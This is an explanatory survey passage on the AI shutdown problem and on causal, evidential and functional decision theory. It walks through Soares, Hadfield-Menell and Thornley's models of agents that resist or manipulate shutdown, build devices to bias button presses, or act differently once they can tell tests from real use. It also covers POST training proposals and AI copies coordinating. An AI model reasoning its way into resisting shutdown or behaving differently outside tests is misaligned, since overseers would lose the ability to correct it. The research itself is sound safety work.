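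An agent with this utility function shuts down when someone presses the button, and won't give up any utility just to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues found that it also won't give up any utility to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Normal operation is worth 10 with software that ignores the off button, but 9.9 with software that obeys it, because that software takes slightly longer to write. If someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running, U_S might be −1,000. The compensating term then rises to 1,010, so the agent still expects 10 and writes the software that ignores the button.

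The agent also has an incentive to manage the news. Suppose it will get a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of U_N, given that the button isn't pressed, would be 10. The compensating term gives the agent the same utility when the arm presses the button. So the agent builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. For the same reason, it would dismantle a device that pressed the button on heads.

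Soares and colleagues compare this to a standard criticism of evidential decision theory (EDT), and suggest that replacing the conditional expectation with some kind of counterfactual might fix it. They think the machinery problem is harder, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. U_S is also hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping everything at once, but clearing the site safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which includes shutting down any subagents.

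### The off-switch game

Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to care why someone presses the button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat the press as information. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but isn't certain what she values. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or turn it off.

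Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act immediately | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to her | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 more than switching off because it keeps the 0.6 chance of gaining 10, and 8 more than acting because it avoids the 0.4 chance of losing 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad for her, even if it is very confident in the plan. But her decision has to depend on what the plan is worth. If she let the robot go ahead half the time at random, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot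 would do better to switch itself off.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose she judges the plan correctly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth 6q − 8(1 − q) = 14q − 8, which is positive if she is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. So this robot should defer even to a poor judge. But if it learns more and comes to think its plan is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7, and deferring is better only if she is right more than about 98 per cent of the time.

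Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to give its passenger an off switch. But a robot that was confident and wrong would treat a competent adult the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

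*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the human and the AI different private information and finds that the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. An AI that knows something the human doesn't may expect her to stop a plan she would approve if she had the same information. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff under optimal play, but it can make the AI defer less often if they can exchange only a limited amount of information.

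Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two other assumptions: that the AI values learning, and that it is certain to learn what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their proof to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. That theorem is about agents that maximise expected utility, and an AI that chose in some other way might not value the information. The second assumption seems even weaker, since it depends on the AI correctly understanding what human behaviour reveals about preferences.

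Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if the agent is uncertain about whether it has the right goal, and not just about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that lacks this kind of uncertainty. Its programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can correct it by showing that they are unhappy. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It still resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because it doesn't treat their objection as evidence that it has the wrong goal.

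### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which general features of an agent make it interfere with its off button. In the setting of his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change how likely a press is and nothing else about what happens afterwards. The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
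- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to evaluate its actions now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
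- Transitivity: the same axiom as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one.

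Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent will often prefer a short run to a long one, or the reverse, if its preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Such an agent can lack a preference between two options only by ranking them equally, so even the smallest improvement to either breaks the tie. Suppose an AI that discovers facts might run for a short or a long time, and might find anything from 0 to 5 facts in either case. For a given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the AI can be indifferent in at most six of them, so it has a preference in at least 30.

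The third theorem shows that patient agents will sacrifice utility to interfere with shutdown. It keeps the second theorem's conditions and adds Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two trajectories (complete histories of states and actions) with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no value in an extra day on which it discovers nothing. Then it prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down overnight, so it would give up today's 50 facts to keep running. An agent too impatient to make this trade would also be less useful.

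A safe agent must therefore violate at least one of these conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead. Training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but an agent can interfere in many ways, including misleading arguments, threats and decoy buttons. It might learn to dislike only the ones it met in training, or dislike them too weakly to pass up an unusually good opportunity. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found.

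The theorems are about what an agent will try to do, so they don't show that it will succeed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that many agents would seem to favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions, but asks whether this supports the claim that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up Completeness by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. A POST agent can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and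 lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Thornley argues that picking at random between long and short trajectories would not make a capable agent resist shutdown half the time, because the agent never actually faces that choice. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could persuade it otherwise, so it will give every length some probability whatever it does. It therefore chooses between gambles that include all the same lengths.

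Thornley predicts how a POST agent will behave from the principle that agents don't give up resources to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent likewise won't give up resources to shift probability from one trajectory length to another, a property he calls Neutrality.

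He tests it on an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The AI must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, but resisting makes it much more likely to run longer.

| Choice | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

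An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each of the two trajectory lengths. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

Decision theorists are wary of this kind of reasoning. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you'll wish you hadn't paid. But paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, so you should pay. Thornley answers that you should pay because you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

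Neutral agents can still plan ahead. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, they behave like expected utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect when they will shut down. Such an agent will give up $1 now for $3 later if it might still be running to collect the $3.

### Objections to the proposal

The same disregard for shutdown makes neutral agents reckless. Suppose an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It will make another $100 if it is still running afterwards, and the chance of that is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals. The expected totals are $100 for work and $3 for theft, but for any given length of run theft brings in $1 more, so the agent steals. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but replies that the agent will then let people turn it off and retrain it to care about breaking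 the law, so they don't have to get all its values right the first time. This is less reassuring if the reckless act does irreversible damage.

Neutrality's guarantee that the agent will allow shutdown applies only when resisting would use up resources the agent could have put toward its goals. Thornley thinks this is nearly always the case, since resisting takes time and energy. One exception is accidental resistance, as when the agent happens to build a paperclip factory on top of the off button. Another arises if the agent takes surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. In the paperclip example, it might then expect to make 10 paperclips after resisting successfully, and Neutrality would no longer rule out resistance. Thornley expects such an agent to put little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be stronger evidence of power.

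The problem of managing the news arises here too. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether staying on is worth $3 or nothing, and people are likely to turn the agent off if the $3 is available. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only if the $3 is available. This would raise its expected earnings given a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33, without changing its earnings given a short run. So the agent would build the robot if it cost nothing. Once the agent knows how the coin has landed, it no longer has this reason to resist. In defence, Thornley argues that the agent must therefore bind itself in advance, which uses resources and gives people a chance to notice.

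Thornley also has to deal with the possibility that an agent might create others to resist shutdown for it. Exact copies would be neutral too, and he argues that it would be hard to remove their neutrality without damaging their abilities. But this argument doesn't cover an agent that uses another AI system that was never neutral.

### Whether the preferences would survive training

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some behaviours more than others, doesn't naturally produce random choices. If the agent can always tell what state it is in, some optimal policy is deterministic, so the agent may learn to pick the same length of time before shutdown every time. Thornley proposes rewarding the agent less for repeating a length, while preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before.

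In an example with invented numbers, an agent plays two rounds and can make each one short or long. It earns 1 for the first round, and for the second it earns 1 if it changes length and 0.5 if it doesn't. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't remember which length it chose in the first round, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, which earns 1.75 on average. In a full training scheme, the agent would also earn more for doing its task well within whichever length it chose.

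Thornley reports that this method worked well when he and four co-authors tried it on simple reinforcement learning agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). The result is evidence that the reward can produce random choices between lengths in a simple setting, but it doesn't show whether a much more capable agent would behave the same way in situations unlike its training. Thornley has the same worry about training an agent to dislike interfering. He expects POST to generalise better because it is simpler. The trainers need only a difference in length, whereas what counts as manipulation depends on complex human preferences.

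The threat of money pumps might also lead an agent to fill in its missing preferences. Thornley again answers that the agent can protect itself by sticking to a plan. Some philosophers consider sticking to a plan in this way irrational, but he points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible. Neutral agents also violate the independence axiom, which exposes them to another kind of money pump. He concedes that this could give them a reason to change their preferences, and relies on the change being difficult, burdensome and easy for people to spot.

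*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these approaches. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human, and requires that blocking a shutdown instruction always be a dominated choice. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to test finished systems by turning any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, so testers wouldn't have to build a scenario for each test.

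## Choosing when copies or predictors of the agent exist

An agent gains nothing by building an arm that presses the agent's off button when a coin lands tails, because the arm has no effect on the coin. The case is less clear when an agent's choice is correlated with someone else's because the other party is a copy of the agent or has an accurate model of it. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) handle such correlations differently, as three standard problems show. Dollars stand for utility in all three.

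### Three problems with the same shape

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
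| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the twin does. But the two will presumably make the same choice, and both do far better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In Newcomb's problem, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past predictions were 99 per cent accurate put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise put nothing in it. She made her prediction and left before the agent chose.

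In the smoking lesion problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal lung cancer. One per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

In each problem, the agent decides whether to take $1,000, and something her act doesn't affect determines whether a further prize of $1,000,000 is available. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twins' dilemma is equivalent to Newcomb's problem. A year earlier, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares want a rule under which the agent takes one box and smokes.

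### The three rules as formulas

The three rules differ in what the agent supposes when she considers an action a. In the formulas, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and E is an average weighted by her probabilities:

EDT: maximise E(V | a, x)

CDT: maximise E(V | do(a), x)

FDT: maximise E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The bar in the EDT formula means "given that", so the agent also updates her beliefs about any predictor or lesion. The "do" in the CDT formula is Pearl's operation, which sets the action to a and recalculates only what the action causes.

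FDT uses the same operation at a different point in the graph. P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph of dependencies, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure on these inputs. That output is a mathematical fact, so the graph includes mathematical facts as well as physical events. It might, for example, have a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336. To evaluate an action a, the agent sets the output of her procedure to a and recalculates everything that depends on it, which includes her own action and might include a twin's action or a prediction.

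A model that contains a variable for the procedure using it is somewhat circular. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself, and the agent can have a variable for its output without knowing the output. They are more concerned about how to construct the graph. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the wider kind of dependence that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graphs in their examples by hand.

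### What each rule recommends

An EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem supposes that she takes only box B. That makes her 99 per cent confident that it is full, so taking it alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she supposes that she takes both boxes, she becomes 99 per cent confident that box B is empty. Taking both is then worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B.

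The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If her accuracy is R, the expected payoff is R × $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 from taking both. These are equal when 2R × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000, or R = 0.5005, so an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60 per cent accurate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and notes that writers on the subject often assume a predictor who is only 90 per cent reliable.

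A CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed. If she thinks it is full with probability p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will leave box B empty, and the agent usually gets $1,000.

An FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but she does so by varying the output of her decision function and letting the prediction change with it. She doesn't have to believe that her choice affects the past. She may even be 99 per cent sure that box B is full, because she knows that FDT agents take one box, and she still leaves box A behind. To evaluate taking both, she supposes that her function outputs that choice, in which case the predictor would probably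 have foreseen it and left box B empty.

CDT again disagrees with EDT and FDT in the twins' dilemma. The CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed and defects, her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. The EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence of her twin's, and the FDT agent treats the two choices as outputs of one function. Both therefore compare $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

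EDT and FDT disagree about whether to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the probabilities from Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent who supposes that she smokes becomes 99 per cent sure that she will get cancer. She therefore values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, and she refrains, although this doesn't reduce her risk of cancer. The CDT agent gives cancer the same probability whether or not she smokes, so she smokes for the extra $1,000. The FDT agent also smokes, because in her graph the cancer doesn't depend on her decision function.

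Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking problem is badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion. The problem also requires the agent not to know her own desires, since she could otherwise infer the lesion from her love of smoking. Eells's defence of EDT, which relies on self-knowledge, implies that the agent should smoke, but also that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

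They offer a case of blackmail as a better test of EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns the truth and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: the house is clean and she will pay when she gets the letter, or it has termites and she won't. Once the letter arrives, paying means the house is clean, so the EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. It only makes her someone who receives the letter when her house is clean. CDT and FDT agents refuse. Self-knowledge doesn't help the EDT agent, because she pays even if she already knows she will.

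| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate, for $1,000,000 | Defect, for $1,000 | Cooperate, for $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | One box, for $990,000 on average | Both boxes, for $11,000 on average | One box, for $990,000 on average |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain, losing $1,000 | Smoke | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Pay $1,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

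### Subjunctive dependence

FDT treats the prediction in Newcomb's problem as depending on the agent's choice, but doesn't treat the cancer that way. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and they may have different designs. But anyone who sees one of them display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, which holds when the behaviour of two systems depends on the same mathematical function, whether or not either causes the other. A shared history might explain why two calculators on Earth agree, but not why a human calculator would agree with one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

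Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence doesn't create this dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

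The predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, a set of notes or a computer simulation. To the extent that the representation is accurate, its output must match the agent's choice. Errors weaken this connection but don't remove it. The lesion in the smoking lesion problem contains no representation of anyone's reasoning, so its correlation with smoking is only statistical.

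Even a CDT agent treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differently if she can act early enough. Before the predictor makes a prediction, she would sign a binding contract to take one box, because the contract would cause the predictor to fill box B. She would turn down a contract not to smoke, because it wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision. A causal theorist can agree, and add that signing the contract no longer helps once the predictor has left.

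Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse CDT agents of imagining the impossible. They compare picturing taking one box while the prediction stays the same to picturing a working calculator that displays 3159 although 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a journal, rejects this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine that her decision function chose one box and that the predictor got it wrong. This scenario is unlikely but possible, because a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time is sometimes wrong.

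### The argument from utility achieved

In the examples so far, FDT agents do at least as well on average as agents who follow either of the other rules. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for FDT mainly on this. They ask whether a theory of rationality could be correct if we should hide it from our children in case they believed it and did worse.

The standard reply, which they attribute to the causal decision theorist James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, because it can't make the lesion go away. Taking only one box is likewise irrational, because it can't put money in that box. If someone pays people to be irrational, rational people will end up poorer, but that isn't a mistake on their part.

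It is always possible to invent a problem that rewards a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who gives money only to people who follow the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule would do very well there, but that would be no reason to adopt it. They think Newcomb's problem is different for two reasons. We already know that the alphabetical rule gives bad answers elsewhere, whereas whether FDT is rational is the point in dispute. And Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to choose, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money, however they reached that decision.

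FDT's advantage depends on which agents we compare. Among everyone who plays Newcomb's game, those who take one box average $979,000 more than those who take both. But among players who all face a full box, or all face an empty one, those who take both get $1,000 more. Schwarz thinks we should compare agents in the same situation, and that selfish CDT agents generally do better by this measure. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

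In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a response to the FDT paper, the philosopher William MacAskill traces some of the confusion to a distinction familiar in ethics, between what makes an act right and how a person should decide. A chess player wins by checkmate, but one who thought only about checkmate would do badly against one who followed ordinary rules of thumb. Similarly, taking both boxes could be rational even if it is better to be the kind of agent who takes one. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle whether they are evaluating acts, agents or decision procedures.

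Someone building an AI system mostly needs to know which procedure to give it. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to score as highly as possible over its lifetime should take into account the effects of the agent being predictable. He also grants that, in conditions like those of the real world, following FDT could leave agents who care only about themselves better off, but he doesn't think this makes those agents' choices rational. An engineer who accepts CDT could still use it to conclude that they should build an agent that follows some other rule.

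### What makes a problem fair

No decision rule can win every possible game, since someone could always punish people for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, but a problem in which a predictor scanned people's brains and fined anyone who followed CDT would not be. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

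Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that shows how hard it is to make this definition of a fair game exact. Suppose a copy of an FDT agent is in the next room, and the rules penalise anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, but agents who follow other decision theories might win. The penalty depends only on what the agents do, so the game seems to meet the definition. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares find it intuitively unfair, and would prefer to see how a CDT agent did against a copy of a CDT agent. They have no general method for converting an unfair game into an equivalent one for a different decision theory.

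Schwarz argues that the definition of a fair problem favours FDT from the start, because the comparison between theories changes with what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If evidence is enough for dependence, EDT will often do best. If dependence means causal influence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. He can see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems over the long run, but only because that reading is tailored to FDT.

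So the amounts that agents win don't settle which choice is rational. But a designer who knows what kinds of predictors and copies an agent will meet can still compare agents by their winnings, without a general definition of fairness.

### Why suppose something impossible

A function's output for a given input is mathematically necessary, so when an FDT agent imagines her decision function giving a different output, she is supposing something impossible. Whether such suppositions make sense is a large question, and Schwarz asks why FDT should need them. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That may be false, but it is possible, since such agents exist.

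Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor predicts the function she actually uses. To make the prediction change along with the choice, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function treats it as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

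This doesn't clearly defeat Schwarz's suggestion. If the agent had been the kind of person who takes one box, the predictor would have examined someone of that kind and probably filled box B. The suggestion has more trouble with twins. If the agent had been a different kind of person, her twin might not have changed with her. A supposition about the function itself changes both of them, even if they have no shared history. This seems to be the main advantage of supposing the impossible.

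But the supposition also affects everyone else who uses FDT. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. The man is certain that being a parent would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. He then has a much worse life than a CDT agent would have. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that FDT at least makes it less likely that such people never exist. Schwarz answered that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

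### Whether two systems run the same function

FDT also assumes that there is a fact about which systems compute the agent's decision function. MacAskill doubts this, and gives the example of a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and vice versa. The calculators' circuits don't determine whether the foreign one works out the sum and then reverses the sign, or does the same thing as ours in a country where people use the minus sign for positive numbers.

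MacAskill thinks the algorithm a physical system runs generally depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what the agent ought to do, would then depend on our interpretation. Under a looser definition of computation, where any suitable mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, a vast number of systems would count as running the agent's algorithm. Some process in the American economy might happen to match it, and when considering a different choice, the agent would then have to suppose that the economy was different too.

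Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are. They could reply that the foreign calculator's display depends on the sum under either description, so a change in the sum would change both displays. This reply handles the minus signs but not the problem of too many mappings. The objection matters least in practice when an AI's developer runs the same file twice on the same kind of machine, because the engineers already have a standard interpretation of its inputs and outputs. It matters more when the other system is a retrained version of the AI, a different model with similar habits, or a human who predicts the AI's behavior from experience.

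### Predictors that sort people into categories

A predictor can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where each person comes from. In another, the predictor paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will find it hard to leave behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these correlations like the one in the smoking lesion problem and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill believes that most ways of predicting people work this way, so FDT would give the same recommendation as CDT in most versions of the problem it was meant to solve. Abram Demski suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this result. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never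 seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

He also objects that no sharp line separates a lesion from a predictor. We can imagine a series of processes, each slightly more like a reasoning agent than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

A simple calculation partly weakens this objection. Suppose that a fraction m of a predictor's forecasts come from a perfect model of the agent, that the rest come from sorting, and that the agent can't tell which kind she faces. Under FDT, taking one box gains m × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so she should take one box when m is above 0.001. The net gain is zero at that threshold and grows smoothly as m rises, so little is at stake near the point where the advice changes. But the calculation assumes that every forecast is clearly one kind or the other, so it doesn't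 cover a single process that is halfway between them.

In a paper dated 22 August 2026, Neal defends CDT by asking how someone could really set up Newcomb's problem. A predictor could sort people into groups, secretly test how often each group takes one box, and base her predictions on the results. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. The predictor always forecasts one box for the smaller group, and forecasts it at random 13.9 per cent of the time for the larger group. She is then right about 77 per cent of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, far above the 50.05 per cent accuracy beyond which EDT recommends taking one box.

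But this is only a Newcomb problem if the participants can't work out what is in box B. Someone who knew these rules and knew that she was in the smaller group could infer that box B was full, so her choice would tell her nothing more and even an EDT agent would take both boxes. If she doesn't know her group, choosing one box is evidence that she is in the smaller one. By EDT's calculation, taking one box is then worth about $770,000 and taking both about $231,000. Neal shows that the conditions for a genuine conflict between EDT and CDT can hold, at least approximately, in several situations of this kind. He thinks that common sense then clearly favours taking both boxes, because a person's choice can't change which group she is in, even though it may reveal it.

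Some people do take one box in such cases. In an experiment published in 1992, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using data from the same 40 people. He also notes that the stakes were only about a dollar and the participants had little time to think.

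Neal's realistic cases challenge EDT but not FDT, which also takes both boxes if the predictor only sorts people into groups. An EDT theorist can still reply that people who take one box end up richer on average.

Neal gives a different answer for predictors who are almost never wrong. He argues that such accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation will be conscious, and a participant won't know whether she is the original or the simulation. In that case, he says, CDT also recommends taking one box. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and wants the original to get the money even if she is the simulation. Taking one box then has a 50 per cent chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000, so the expected gain is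 $500,000 and the expected loss is $500.

The participants in Neal's standard problem are human, and he considers such simulations of humans beyond present technology. A developer can do the equivalent for an AI system by running its program again. A CDT agent that couldn't tell a test from real use might therefore take one box, provided that during a test it still cared about what would happen in real use. If it could tell them apart, it would take both boxes in real use, and a developer who could reproduce the conditions of real use in a simulation could predict this.

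### Many copies of one AI

The twins' dilemma becomes more serious as the number of copies grows. Suppose 100 copies of an AI share some hardware, and each can claim extra processing time that raises its own payoff by 1 but lowers each other copy's payoff by 0.1. A CDT copy that cares only about its own payoff will claim the time, since its claim doesn't cause the others to make theirs. All 100 copies reason this way, so each gains 1 and loses 9.9, a net loss of 8.9. EDT copies don't claim the time, because claiming it would be evidence that the others were claiming it too. FDT copies don't claim it either, because one function determines what they all do.

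Changing what the copies care about would also solve this problem. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent will cooperate with her twin if she cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating raises their combined payoff whatever the twin does, from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect AI systems to face problems of that kind often. Copies of an AI that all want the same thing for the world, rather than for themselves, already care about each other's payoffs as Schwarz recommends.

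Even agents that all gain from the same result may fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. They claim that CDT agents won't vote unless they are convinced that the others will, but with these payoffs a CDT agent should vote if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine will all vote. CDT agents will all vote if they expect each other to vote, and will all stay home if they expect each other to stay home, but nothing in CDT determines which they should expect. FDT agents conclude that they will all reason alike, so they vote.

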